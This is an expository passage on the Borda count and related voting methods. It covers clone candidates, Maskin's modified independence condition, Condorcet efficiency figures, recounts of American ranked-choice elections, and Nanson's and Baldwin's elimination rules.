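A candidate's average position depends on which other candidates are on the ballot. Suppose eleven voters sit at the points 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10 on a line from left to right, and each prefers nearer candidates to more distant ones. A stands at 5¼ and B at 6¼. The voters from 0 to 5 prefer A, who wins by 6 to 5. Then C enters at 8¼ and D at 10¼:

| Candidate | Voters who prefer it to A | to B | to C | to D | Borda score |
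|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 6 | 7 | 8 | 21 |
| B | 5 | – | 8 | 9 | 22 |
| C | 4 | 3 | – | 10 | 17 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 1 | – | 6 |

B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B, and A still beats every rival head to head. Two voters account for the whole change. The voter at 7 ranks B, C, A, D and the voter at 8 ranks C, B, D, A. Each has a newcomer between B and A, and so gives B a lead of two points over A where it used to be one. (If only C had entered, A and B would have tied on 13.)

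A party can bring this about on purpose by cloning, which means running extra candidates who resemble its main one. Say B's party adds k candidates whom every voter ranks directly below B. A's supporters still give A one point more than B, but B's supporters now give B k + 1 points more than A. If a share p of the voters prefers A, then A wins only if p is greater than (1 − p)(k + 1), or

$$p > \frac{k+1}{k+2}$$

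There are now k + 2 candidates, so the (m−1)/m threshold becomes (k+1)/(k+2). With enough clones, B's party can overturn any majority short of unanimity. One clone is enough against a 60% majority, and nine are enough against a 90% majority. In the five-voter election, C acts as a clone of B, since it is directly below B on all five ballots. Without C, A beats B by 3 to 2.

The trick depends on voters agreeing that the extra candidates are worse than B. Suppose A leads B by 60% to 40% and B's party adds one clone, whom half the voters in each camp rank above B. A then scores 1.2 points per voter, and B and the clone score 0.9 each, so A still wins. A's party can also retaliate with a clone of its own. If each party runs one inferior clone, A leads B again, by 2.2 points per voter to 1.8. Under plurality, a party has an incentive to avoid running similar candidates, because they split its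 vote.

The problem appears milder in ballots from real elections. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (2025) applied five voting rules to Scottish local elections and scored how consistent each rule's ranking stays when candidates drop out. The Borda count most often scored highest. In one Renfrewshire ward in 2022 it scored 0.93, against 0.80 for plurality and 0.73 for the single transferable vote, the method Scotland uses. But Scottish parties had no reason to nominate candidates with a Borda count in mind, so these figures are weak evidence of how the rule performs under deliberate cloning.

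### Maskin's weaker independence condition

Kenneth Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives is a modern form of Condorcet's complaint about irrelevant candidates. It requires the collective ranking of x and y to depend only on how each voter ranks x against y. Arrow proved that with three or more candidates, no method can meet this condition while also producing a consistent ranking from every possible set of voters' rankings, respecting unanimous preferences and avoiding making one voter a dictator. Majority comparison meets the independence condition but sometimes produces cycles instead of a ranking.

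The economist Eric Maskin accepts the purpose of Arrow's condition, which is to prevent vote splitting. Maskin illustrates it with invented figures for the 2016 Republican primaries:

| Share of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40% | Trump, Kasich, Rubio |
| 25% | Rubio, Kasich, Trump |
| 35% | Kasich, Trump, Rubio |

Trump wins under plurality, though 60% prefer Kasich to Trump, because Rubio takes first-place votes that would otherwise go to Kasich. If the middle group ranked Kasich, Trump, Rubio, Kasich would have 60% of the first-place votes and any reasonable method would elect him. Every voter ranks Kasich and Trump in the same order in both cases, so under Arrow's condition Kasich must finish above Trump in both.

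Maskin objects that the condition also discards evidence of how strongly voters feel. Suppose 45% of voters rank x, z, y and 55% rank y, x, z. Per 100 voters, x wins the Borda count with 145 points to y's 110. If the 45% move z to the bottom and rank x, y, z, then y wins by 155 to 145. Arrow's condition forbids this reversal because no voter has changed the order of x and y. But z's position is evidence of how strongly voters prefer one to the other, even though no voter ranks z first. If we know nothing to distinguish the three candidates in advance, a voter who places z between x and y has, on average, a larger gap in utility between x and y than a voter who places z above or below both, because x and y are then the voter's best and worst candidates.

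Maskin therefore proposes modified independence of irrelevant alternatives. Take any two candidates, x and y, and any two profiles. The collective ranking of x and y must be the same in both profiles if:

1. each voter ranks x and y in the same order in both, and
2. each voter ranks the same number of candidates between x and y in both.

Arrow's condition omits the second requirement. A supporter writing in Marginal Revolution's *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025) suggests calling the version with both requirements "middle IIA". The Borda count satisfies this version because a voter's contribution to the difference between x's and y's scores depends only on the order in which the voter ranks them and the number of candidates between them. Plurality violates it because, in the primary example, no voter ranks Rubio between Kasich and Trump, yet Rubio still changes which of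 them wins.

The start of Maskin's proof applies to the five-voter election. If a third of the voters rank A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, any method that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike must declare a tie. Two thirds of these voters put A one place above B, and one third put B two places above A. By modified independence, A and B must tie whenever the voters divide in that way. A further condition is that a tied candidate who rises on some ballots moves ahead. B must then finish ahead of A if more than a third of the voters put B two places above A and the rest put A one place above B. In the five-voter election the share is two fifths, so anyone who accepts these conditions must rank B above A, even if they have not agreed to count points.

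Maskin needs two further conditions to cover every profile. One is continuity, which rules out isolated exceptions at the boundary between a win for x and a win for y. The other is ranking consistency, which requires that if separate groups of voters each arrive at the same ranking without ties, its top candidate also wins when the groups combine. This is far weaker than the consistency in Young's theorem, and nearly all standard methods satisfy it. Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only method that meets all of his conditions.

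The theorem treats the electorate as a continuum, and later work shows what changes with a finite number of voters. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructed three-candidate rules that are far from the Borda count but still satisfy modified independence, equal treatment of voters and candidates, and the conditions on responding to support. So with three candidates, extra conditions are needed to single out the Borda count. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves that they are unnecessary with more than three candidates and finitely many voters, where only the Borda count satisfies modified independence, equal treatment and respect for unanimous preferences. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, also derive the Borda count, but they replace continuity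 with a requirement that small changes in preferences not have outsized effects.

Critics can accept the mathematics and still reject modified independence. *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025) also treats Arrow's condition as too strong, but weakens it in a way that suits majority methods, following Ariel Rubinstein's 1980 work on ranking candidates by the number of rivals they beat. It also tests methods for immunity to spoilers, which depends on how a spoiler is defined. Maskin counts a candidate as a spoiler only if it changes the result between two others by moving from the bottom of every ballot to the top of some. In the eleven-voter election, C and D change the result between B and A by being ranked between them, so modified independence permits their effect.

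Inferring strength of preference from rankings is also weakest where cloning is a danger. The inference assumes that nothing distinguishes the candidates in advance. Maskin defends this assumption by arguing that a society chooses its voting method before it knows who will stand, but parties choose their candidates after they know the method. If C is a near-copy of B, a voter who ranks B, C, A need not prefer B to A more strongly than one who ranks B, A, C. Maskin's argument suits a committee with a fixed list of distinct options much better than an election in which parties decide how many names go on the ballot.

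### The majoritarian case

With two candidates, the Borda count is the same as majority rule. Each voter's preference counts once, and hardly anyone objects. In the five-voter election, each B-supporter's preference for B over A counts twice as much as each A-supporter's preference for A over B, because B's supporters rank C between the two. A majoritarian sees this as treating voters unequally, based on a guess about how strongly they feel. The result is also unstable, because A's supporters would win a straight vote between A and B by 3 to 2 if they could demand one later. A Condorcet winner would win any such vote.

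*Condorcet Voting* (Foley and Maskin, 2025) shows that majority comparison also favours compromise when voters and candidates line up from left to right, although people often present it as the opposite of the Borda count in this respect. If each voter likes candidates less the further they are from the voter's favourite on either side, the median voter's favourite is the Condorcet winner, by a theorem of Duncan Black's. Against any candidate further to the right, the median voter and everyone to the left support that favourite, and together they make up more than half the electorate. The same holds in reverse against candidates on the left. In the eleven-voter election, the median voter is at 5 and prefers A. A remains the Condorcet winner however many candidates enter on the far right, so B's party gains nothing by running them.

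There is also an axiomatic argument for majority comparison. *Elections and Strategic Voting* (Partha Dasgupta and Maskin, 2019) uses a version of independence that requires a winner to still win if some of the losers drop out. The Borda count fails this condition in the five-voter election, where B loses to A once C withdraws. Dasgupta and Maskin had proved in 2008 that majority comparison satisfies this condition and three others (equal treatment, respect for unanimity and a clear winner) whenever the voters' possible rankings contain no Condorcet cycle. If any other method based on rankings satisfies all four for some set of possible rankings, majority comparison does too.

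A Condorcet winner may not exist, so a majoritarian needs a second rule for those cases. Foley and Maskin consider this a small problem in practice, citing a study of 185 American ranked-choice elections without a first-round majority, in which all but two had a Condorcet winner. They credit the Borda count with always producing a winner and with taking account of how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another. For political elections, which supply the leading example for Maskin's theorem, they still prefer Condorcet voting, mainly because the Borda count gives voters a reason to rank their favourite's closest rival lower than they really prefer.

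## How often the Borda count elects the Condorcet winner

The five-voter election and Condorcet's 81 voters are constructed examples, so they give no idea how often the Borda winner and the Condorcet winner differ. The usual measure is Condorcet efficiency, the probability that a rule elects the Condorcet winner, given that there is one:

$$\text{Condorcet efficiency} = \frac{P(\text{a Condorcet winner exists and the rule elects it})}{P(\text{a Condorcet winner exists})}$$

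The calculation includes only elections that have a Condorcet winner. The result depends on how the ballots are generated, and theorists mostly use three models for this.

Under impartial culture, each voter independently picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. In a large electorate, this makes every head-to-head contest nearly a tie. Among a million voters, the typical margin is about a thousand votes. Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015) point out in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* that real elections are very different.

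Impartial anonymous culture makes every tally equally likely instead. A tally records how many voters chose each ranking, but not which voters. Three voters and three candidates allow 216 different lists of ballots but only 56 tallies, and in six of those tallies all three voters agree. The chance of unanimity is therefore 6/56 (about 11%), compared with 6/216 (about 3%) under impartial culture. Drawing ballots from an urn produces the same model if the urn starts with one ballot of each ranking and each ballot drawn is returned with a copy. Because of the added copies, later voters tend to agree with earlier ones, so lopsided results are common.

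Spatial models place voters and candidates at points in a space with one dimension for each political issue, and each voter prefers nearer candidates. The eleven-voter election was a spatial model with one issue.

### Three candidates

For three candidates and a very large electorate, the efficiencies are known exactly or to several decimal places:

| Rule | Impartial culture | Impartial anonymous culture |
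|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 90.1% | 41/45 = 91.1% |
| Plurality | 75.7% | 119/135 = 88.1% |
| Veto | 75.7% | 17/27 = 63.0% |

William Gehrlein and Peter Fishburn published the method behind the first column in 1979, and Gehrlein and Lepelley (2018) give its values in *The Significant Impact of Abstentions on Election Outcomes*. Gehrlein also found the fractions in the second column, which Wilson and Pritchard (2012) confirmed in *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* by computing volumes. (Gehrlein and Lepelley's own table has the fractions for the Borda count and veto the wrong way round, but its decimals are right.)

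The calculation for impartial culture also shows why the Borda count comes out ahead. A Condorcet winner A who wins on points has four leads: a majority over B, a majority over C, and a higher score than each of them. In a large electorate these leads follow a joint normal distribution, so only the correlations between them matter. With second place again worth s times as much as first, the correlation between A's majority margin over B and A's lead over B in points is

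$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{3(1-s+s^2)}}$$

The correlation between A's margin over a rival and A's lead in points over the same rival is greatest at s = 1/2, the Borda count, where it equals 0.94. It is 0.82 for both plurality and veto, because the formula gives the same value for s and 1 − s. The correlation between A's margin over one rival and A's lead in points over the other also peaks at s = 1/2. The stronger these correlations are, the more likely A is to lead both rivals in both margin and points. Under impartial culture, the Borda count therefore has the highest Condorcet efficiency of any scoring rule in the large-electorate limit.

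Plurality does nearly as well as the Borda count under impartial anonymous culture because lopsided tallies often contain an outright majority. In 9/16 of large elections, some candidate has more than half the first places. Plurality always elects such a candidate, but the Borda count sometimes doesn't. Wilson and Pritchard's joint probabilities imply that, among elections with a Condorcet winner, both rules elect that candidate in 81.8%, the Borda count alone in 9.3% and plurality alone in 6.3%.

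All scoring rules choose the same winner in about 52% of large elections under this model, so comparing them across all elections makes their differences look smaller. *Should voters be required to rank candidates in an election?* therefore considers only cases where the Borda count, plurality and veto pick different winners. *Further Support for Ranking Candidates in Elections* adds measures of how coherent the voters' preferences are, and reports that asking voters for rankings considerably increases Condorcet efficiency.

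### The best scoring rule

Under impartial anonymous culture, the Borda count has a Condorcet efficiency of 91.1%, slightly below the 92.5% of the best scoring rule, which makes second place worth about 0.372 of a first place. Cervone, Gehrlein and Zwicker derive this optimum in *Which Scoring Rule Maximizes Condorcet Efficiency?* and explain the flaw in Van Newenhizen's 1992 argument that the Borda count is best.

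Their formulas help explain why the optimum lies where it does. With three candidates and no ties, a Condorcet winner implies a complete majority ranking, say A over B over C. A rule can elect A either by reproducing that ranking or by placing A first but C above B.

| Rule | Whole ranking correct | Only the winner correct | Elects the Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 82.2% | 8.9% | 91.1% |
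| Plurality | 56.1% | 32.0% | 88.1% |

The Borda count's equal steps maximise the first column and plurality's points maximise the second, so a rule between the two gives the highest total. The Borda count is the better choice for anyone who wants the whole majority ranking. It is also the scoring rule most likely to put any given pair of candidates in the majority's order, which it does 91.0% of the time.

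The optimised rule is a small improvement, and Wilson and Pritchard suggest that it may not be worth the trouble. In about 0.13% of elections, it elects a candidate who loses every head-to-head comparison, which the Borda count never does. It also would not elect A in the five-voter election, where B's threshold is one third.

### More candidates and correlated preferences

As candidates are added under impartial culture, Condorcet winners become rarer. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) derives the limiting probability and recalls an equivalent formula that May published in 1971. Multiplied by m, to cover every candidate, May's formula becomes

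$$P(\text{a Condorcet winner exists}) = \frac{m}{\sqrt{\pi}}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-u^2}\,(1-\Phi(u))^{m-1}\,du$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The Borda count also becomes less likely to elect the Condorcet winner when there is one, because every extra candidate is another rival who might overtake that winner on points.

| Candidates | A Condorcet winner exists | Borda efficiency | Plurality efficiency |
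|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91.2% | 90.1% | 75.7% |
| 4 | 82.5% | 89% | 69% |
| 5 | 74.9% | 85% | 60% |

The efficiencies for four candidates come from a 1978 simulation by Chamberlin and Cohen, and those for five candidates come from one by Samuel Merrill. Both simulations used 1,000 voters, and Accurate Democracy's *Comparison of Voting Systems* reprints both sets of results. Merrill's *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems* (1984) compared voting rules under both random and spatial assumptions.

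Merrill's spatial figures for five candidates cover eight versions of the model, which vary the number of issues, the correlation between issues and how widely the candidates are spread. The Borda count's efficiency stays between 84% and 92% in all of them. Plurality's ranges from 21% to 81% and is lowest when the candidates are more moderate than the voters. A central candidate then has rivals on several sides who take most of the first places, but voters on every side still tend to rank the central candidate fairly high, so the candidate's Borda score stays high. Chamberlin and Cohen found the same pattern with four candidates and four issues. As the candidates spread out, the Borda count's efficiency rises from 85% to 97% and plurality's from 27% to 70%.

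Feld and Grofman (1988) proved in *The Borda count in n-dimensional issue space* that the Borda and Condorcet winners coincide on a single issue when every point on the line is available as an alternative. They differed in the eleven-voter election because the extra candidates all stood on one side. With several issues, the two winners are distinct except in very implausible circumstances. But they can still be close together, so this doesn't contradict the high efficiencies in elections with only four or five candidates.

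### American ranked-choice elections

The Borda count elects the Condorcet winner more often with real ballots than in the models. Fox and Bruyns recounted 421 American ranked-choice elections from 2004 to 2023 under five versions of the Borda count. About three quarters of the elections came from Minneapolis, New York, San Francisco, Alaska and Oakland. All but two of the 421 elections had a Condorcet winner.

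Three versions use equal steps and differ in how they score incomplete ballots. One uses averaging and another uses rounding down. The third uses a harsher form of rounding up, in which last place on a full ballot earns 1 point but an unranked candidate gets 0. The other two versions combine averaging with larger steps towards the top. With six candidates, the quadratic version gives 16, 11, 7, 4, 2 and 1 points, and the exponential version gives 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

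| Version | Elected the Condorcet winner | Majority favourites who lost | Spoiler failures | Truncation failures | Compromise failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 96.9% | 1 of 228 | 4.3% | 22.3% | 13.8% |
| Rounding down | 94.5% | 3 of 228 | 9.6% | impossible | 20.4% |
| Rounding up, harsher form | 95.2% | 3 of 228 | 3.3% | 46.6% | 10% |
| Quadratic | 96.7% | 0 of 228 | 5.1% | 17.8% | 16.6% |
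| Exponential | 97.4% | 0 of 228 | 4.8% | 12.1% | 17.6% |

A spoiler failure occurs when removing some losing candidates would change the winner. Fox and Bruyns checked for this only in the 396 elections with ten or fewer candidates. In a truncation failure, a group of voters could have elected a candidate they preferred by ranking fewer names. In a compromise failure, they could have done so by moving a candidate they ranked lower to the top.

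Easy cases account for much of the high success rates. In 228 elections one candidate had a majority of first places, and averaging missed only one of these candidates. In the other 191 elections with a Condorcet winner, it missed 12, for an efficiency of about 94%, which is still higher than the models predict for three candidates. Instant runoff, which repeatedly drops the candidate with the fewest first places, did even better in an earlier study of a similar set of elections, missing the Condorcet winner in only 1.1% of them.

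Sarah Vance was the only majority favourite who lost under averaging. Vance, a Republican, ran against two independents, Louis Flora and Ginger Bryant, for an Alaska House seat in 2022, and had 4,960 of the 9,519 first places. Over 90% of the other voters ranked Vance last or not at all, while Flora received second places from both Vance's and Bryant's supporters. With 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place, Flora wins by 11,352 points to 11,259.5. Vance would have won if Bryant had not stood. Flora also wins under rounding down, because most of Vance's supporters listed nobody else and so gave Vance only one point each.

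Steeper points can defeat a Condorcet winner who would win with equal steps. In the 2008 election for county executive in Pierce County, Washington, the three versions with equal steps elected the Condorcet winner, Pat McCarthy, but the quadratic and exponential versions elected Shawn Bunney, who had the most first places. In the 2021 Democratic primary for Queens borough president, all five versions elected Crowley, who had more second places than Richards, the Condorcet winner. Richards beat Crowley head to head by 92,222 votes to 91,153.

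The oddest failure came from a two-candidate race in San Leandro, California, in 2018. Aguilar had 11,902 first places and Thomas 11,358, but the harsher form of rounding up elected Thomas by 30,286 points to 30,226. A ballot naming only one candidate gave that candidate a two-point lead, while a ballot ranking both gave its first choice a one-point lead. More of Thomas's supporters than Aguilar's had named only one candidate. Scoring last place as 0 removes the problem, because both kinds of ballot then give a one-point lead.

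The Borda count also elects the Condorcet winner in some well-known cases where instant runoff did not. In Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022, instant runoff elected Mary Peltola, although Nick Begich was the Condorcet winner. All five versions of the Borda count elect Begich.

### Utility efficiency

A rule that misses the Condorcet winner may still elect someone good for the voters as a whole. Utility efficiency measures how much of the attainable total utility the winner delivers, counting from what a randomly chosen candidate would give:

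$$\text{utility efficiency} = \frac{\text{average utility of winners} - \text{average utility of random candidates}}{\text{average utility of best candidates} - \text{average utility of random candidates}}$$

In the earlier five-voter election, the expected totals under uniform utilities are 2.75 for A, 3.0 for B and 1.75 for C, so choosing a candidate at random gives 2.5 on average. Electing B improves on that average by 0.5, the most possible, and electing A improves on it by half as much. Condorcet efficiency counts electing A as a complete success and electing B as a complete failure.

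Merrill's five-candidate simulations show the same divergence on a larger scale. Each cell below gives Condorcet efficiency, then utility efficiency, in per cent. The spatial columns use two correlated issues. Black's method elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise.

| Rule | Impartial culture | Candidates as spread out as voters | Candidates half as spread out |
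|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 60 / 70 | 57 / 64 | 21 / −1 |
| Instant runoff | 82 | 88 | 40 |
| Borda count | 85 / 95 | 86 / 98 | 84 / 97 |
| Black's method | 100 / 93 | 100 / 97 | 100 / 96 |
| Always elect the candidate with most utility | 78 / 100 | 83 / 100 | 80 / 100 |

The instant runoff row shows utility efficiency only. Its Condorcet efficiencies in the same three columns are 88, 78 and 34.

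Under impartial culture, instant runoff elects the Condorcet winner slightly more often than the Borda count does, but produces much less utility. Every miss lowers Condorcet efficiency by the same amount, whether the winner is nearly as good as the Condorcet winner or far worse. The quarter of these elections that have no Condorcet winner count toward utility efficiency but not Condorcet efficiency. Plurality's utility efficiency of −1 means its winners were slightly worse than candidates chosen at random.

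The bottom row shows that no rule can be perfect on both measures. Under impartial culture, when there is a Condorcet winner, it is the candidate with the most utility only 78% of the time, so a rule that always maximized utility would have a lower Condorcet efficiency than the Borda count. The two candidates can differ because majority comparisons count slight and strong preferences equally, which total utility does not. Still, the utility efficiency of Black's method is at most two points below that of the Borda count in these columns, so Condorcet winners are usually good candidates by the utilitarian standard.

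As the number of candidates grows, the Borda count elects the Condorcet winner less often, but its utility efficiency rises. *Election Simulator 3000*, an open-source program, reproduces Weber's calculations of utility efficiency with independent uniform utilities. The Borda count rises from 86.5% with three candidates to 91.3% with five and 95.4% with ten, while plurality falls from 75.1% to 50.8%. Weber's figures are lower than Merrill's for the same number of candidates, so only the trend is comparable. In a long ranking, a candidate's place closely reflects the voter's utility, which helps the Borda count elect the candidate with the highest total utility.

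The Borda count and Black's method perform almost equally well on more realistic data. Green-Armytage and colleagues built 126,637 three-candidate elections from German surveys in which people rated politicians, and measured how often each rule elected the candidate with the highest total rating. The Borda count did so in 95.4% of elections, Black's method in 95.2% and plurality in 90.3%. In their spatial model with a single issue, methods that always elect the Condorcet winner, such as Black's, did better than every scoring rule, including the Borda count.

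### Turnout and sincerity

Most of these calculations assume that everyone votes. Gehrlein and Lepelley let some voters abstain and asked how often a rule elects the Condorcet winner of the whole electorate. With three candidates and 40% turnout, the Borda count's efficiency falls to 61% under impartial culture and 56% under their version of impartial anonymous culture. The impartial culture figure is low partly because that model produces tiny margins, which random abstention easily overturns.

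The assumption of sincere ballots is more serious for the Borda count. Green-Armytage and colleagues argue that it is least plausible for rules that often reward insincerity, which makes the efficiency of those rules harder to predict. The American ballots don't show how sincerely people would vote under the Borda count, because voters cast them under instant runoff, which gives them no reason to bury a rival. In the Alaska House race, a small change would have been enough for Vance to win the Borda count under averaging. If 186 of the 735 voters who ranked Vance first, Flora second and Bryant third had listed only Vance, each would have taken half a point from Flora, and Vance would have finished first.

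## Recounting after the weakest candidates are removed

Officials can repeat a Borda count by removing weak candidates and recounting the same ballots, or voters can change their ballots after seeing the result, which is called iterative voting. Recounting doesn't require voters to vote again, and under some rules for removing candidates, it always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one.

### Above and below the mean

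Each ballot hands out 0 + 1 + ... + (m−1) = m(m−1)/2 points, so the mean score of the m candidates is n(m−1)/2. A Condorcet winner has more than n/2 supporters against each of its m−1 rivals, and its Borda score is the sum of those numbers. Therefore

$$\text{score of a Condorcet winner} > \frac{n(m-1)}{2} = \text{mean score}$$

A Condorcet loser is a candidate who loses to every rival head to head. Fewer than half the voters prefer it in each comparison, so its Borda score is below the mean. Some candidate always scores at least the mean, so a Condorcet loser can never win a Borda count. In the five-voter election (three ballots A, B, C and two B, C, A), the mean is 5, the Condorcet winner A has 6 points, and the Condorcet loser C has 2. Other candidates can still score higher than the Condorcet winner, as B does with 7.

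The Melbourne mathematician Edward Nanson based a voting method on this fact in *Methods of election*, a paper read in October 1882. Its chapter *Cases of More than Three Candidates* contains the proof for any number of candidates.

The Borda count is the only scoring rule that offers this protection against Condorcet losers. *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules* (2026) credits this result to Fishburn and Gehrlein in 1976. A few ballots with three candidates are enough to show why. Suppose first place earns 1 point, second place s points and last place 0.

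- If s is more than 1/2, take the ballots A, C, B and B, C, A. Every pair splits evenly, but C has 2s points and the others have 1 each.
- If s is less than 1/2, take C, A, B; C, B, A; A, B, C; and B, A, C. Every pair again splits evenly, but C has 2 points and the others have 1 + 2s each.

If we repeat the ballots until C leads by more than a point, then add one ballot ranking A first, B second and C third, C loses to both A and B by a single vote but still wins the election. Under plurality, this can happen with only nine ballots. C wins with four first places to A's three and B's two, although five voters prefer A to C and five prefer B to C.

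### Nanson's and Baldwin's methods

Nanson's method works as follows:

1. Calculate the Borda scores as if only the remaining candidates had been on the ballot.
2. Remove every candidate whose score is at or below the mean.
3. If more than one candidate is left, go back to step 1.

Baldwin's method changes only step 2, removing just the candidate with the lowest score. It is named after Baldwin's *The Technique of the Nanson Preferential Majority System of Election* (1926), but Nanson had already described it in *A Modification of Proposed Method* as a usually more tedious variant in use at the Trinity College Dialectic Society.

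On the five-voter election the two methods take the same path:

| Round | A | B | C | Mean | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 5 | C |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | – | 2.5 | B |

A wins. With C gone, B's large win over C no longer counts, and B is left with the narrow defeat by A.

A Condorcet winner always survives. Removing a candidate doesn't change how anyone ranks the others, so the Condorcet winner is still the Condorcet winner among those who remain, and by the theorem, its score is above the mean in every round. Nanson's method never removes a candidate above the mean, and neither does Baldwin's, since the lowest score can't be above the mean.

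This also deals with part of the cloning problem. In the eleven-voter election, B led on points only because C and D had joined the race on the far right. Both methods remove D, then C, and A beats B by 6 to 5. Under either method, a party can't defeat a Condorcet winner by nominating extra candidates whom the Condorcet winner beats.

Goto and Nakada credit J. H. Smith with showing in 1973 that, among elimination methods based on scoring rules, only those using the Borda score are sure to elect the Condorcet winner. Instant runoff instead eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, which is why it eliminated Nick Begich in Alaska. Later in 2022, Edward Foley and Eric Maskin proposed essentially Baldwin's method for American elections, under the name Total Vote Runoff.

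Nanson also proved something for elections with no Condorcet winner. Suppose the candidates divide into two groups, and everyone in the top group beats everyone in the bottom group head to head. Then the winner comes from the top group. Comparisons within the top group give its members n/2 supporters on average, and comparisons with the bottom group give them more than n/2. The top group's average score is therefore above the overall mean, so at least one of its members survives each round. (Under Baldwin's method, the last member left would be a Condorcet winner among the remaining candidates, and so safe.)

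The counting is laborious by hand. In the chapter *Method Proposed*, Nanson expected one count to settle a three-candidate election about half the time, and he expected an election with eight candidates to take about three rounds. Baldwin describes a quicker method, which extends one that G. Hogben published in 1913. Scrutineers tabulate how many voters prefer each candidate to each other candidate. Every later round only requires adding up columns, so removing one candidate at a time takes a few extra minutes. At the University of Melbourne's elections of December 1925, about a dozen scrutineers needed about 13 hours to count 1,550 ballots with six candidates and 688 with nine. They spent a third of that time opening envelopes and checking names. If a voter expressed no preference between two candidates, each got half a vote in that comparison, which is equivalent to the averaging scheme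 for incomplete ballots. Marquette, Michigan, tried Nanson's method for city elections but repealed it in 1933 because the count was too complicated.

### When the two methods disagree

Nanson's and Baldwin's methods can elect different candidates only if there is no Condorcet winner. Felsenthal and Nurmi, in *Monotonicity violations by Borda's elimination and Nanson's rules*, give an example with 29 voters:

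| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 8 | B, C, A |
| 6 | A, B, C |
| 6 | C, A, B |
| 4 | B, A, C |
| 3 | A, C, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

In an election with three candidates, A beats B by 15 to 14, B beats C by 18 to 11 and C beats A by 16 to 13. The Borda scores are 28 for A, 32 for B and 27 for C, with a mean of 29. Nanson's method removes both A and C, because their scores are below the mean, and elects B. Baldwin's method removes only C, which has the lowest score, and then elects A, because A beats B.

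Every candidate here loses to another in a pairwise contest. B loses by one vote and A by three, so Nanson's method overrules the smaller majority by electing B. In a three-candidate cycle, it always elects the candidate with the narrowest defeat. Nanson objected to the variant because it sometimes elects a different candidate.

*Manipulation of Nanson's and Baldwin's Rules* (2011) mentions a stranger defect of Baldwin's method, which can pick the same candidate as both best and worst. This happens with the same 29 ballots. If every ballot is reversed, so that each voter's favourite becomes the least favourite, the scores become 30 for A, 26 for B and 31 for C. B is removed, A beats C by 16 to 13, and A wins again. Nanson's method can't do this, because its winner has a score above the mean, and reversing the ballots puts that score below the mean.

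### What the recount costs

The most obvious drawback is that the winner may not have the best average position. In the five-voter election, A wins with an average position of 1.8, although B's is 1.6. Under Nanson's method, the winner's average position is at least better than the midpoint, (m+1)/2, because the winner had to get through the first round. Baldwin's method doesn't guarantee this. In the 29-voter election, its winner, A, has an average position of 3 − 28/29, or about 2.03, worse than the midpoint of 2.

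The recount can also break monotonicity, the principle that more support should never hurt a candidate. The Borda count itself is safe, since moving a candidate up a ballot raises its score and nobody else's. Felsenthal and Nurmi take this counterexample for Baldwin's method from Peter Fishburn:

| Voters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 5 | B, C, A | B, C, A |
| 5 | C, A, B | C, A, B |
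| 2 | C, B, A | C, A, B |

Before the change, A has 21 points, B 20 and C 19. C goes out and A beats B by 13 to 7. Then the last two voters move A up from third place to second. A now has 23 points, B 18 and C 19, so B goes out instead, and C beats A by 12 to 8. A loses the election by gaining support, because the extra support came at the expense of B, the opponent A could beat. (pref-voting, a software library for voting theory, lists a failure with only five voters, though it starts from a three-way tie.)

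Felsenthal and Nurmi prove that this can't happen to a Condorcet winner, who remains one after gaining support. They also prove that Nanson's method is immune with three candidates. With four or more, both methods can fail, and neither is safer in every case. They quote a calculation of how often failures are possible in large three-candidate elections under impartial anonymous culture. Baldwin's method is open to a monotonicity failure in 4.4% of these elections, including cases where losing support would make a loser win. The figure is 5.7% for a runoff between the two candidates with the most first places. The rate should be lower where Condorcet winners are more common than in the model, as they are in the American ballots. No comparable estimates seem to exist for four or more candidates.

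Removing candidates and recounting also violates consistency, the principle that a candidate who wins in each of two districts should win when their votes are combined. Suppose the five-voter election, which A wins, is one district. A second district has six voters, two each with the rankings B, A, C; A, C, B; and C, B, A. Every candidate there gets 6 points, so A is one of three tied winners. When the districts are combined, A has 12 points, B has 13 and C has 8. C is eliminated, and B beats A by 6 votes to 5.

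The same failure occurs with any method that always elects the Condorcet winner and treats all voters equally and all candidates equally. B also beats C, by 7 to 4, so B is the Condorcet winner of the combined electorate. Such a method must choose A in the five-voter district and B in the combined electorate, and equal treatment forces it to declare a tie in the other district, so it cannot be consistent.

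Black's method elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. It is monotone, because raising the winner on some ballots can't turn anyone else into a Condorcet winner or increase anyone else's score. But unlike Nanson's method, it can elect a candidate outside the top group, who may win on points by beating a very weak candidate by a wide margin. A voter who minds that more than the occasional monotonicity failure has a reason to prefer the recount.

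### Recursive Borda aggregation

Nanson's and Baldwin's methods belong to a family that Goto and Nakada define in their 2026 paper and call recursive Borda rules. In each round, such a rule uses only the current Borda scores to decide which candidates to remove. It must treat all candidates alike, remove the same candidates if every ballot is copied the same number of times, and remove every candidate with the lowest score. It stops when all the remaining candidates have equal scores, and candidates who last longer rank higher.

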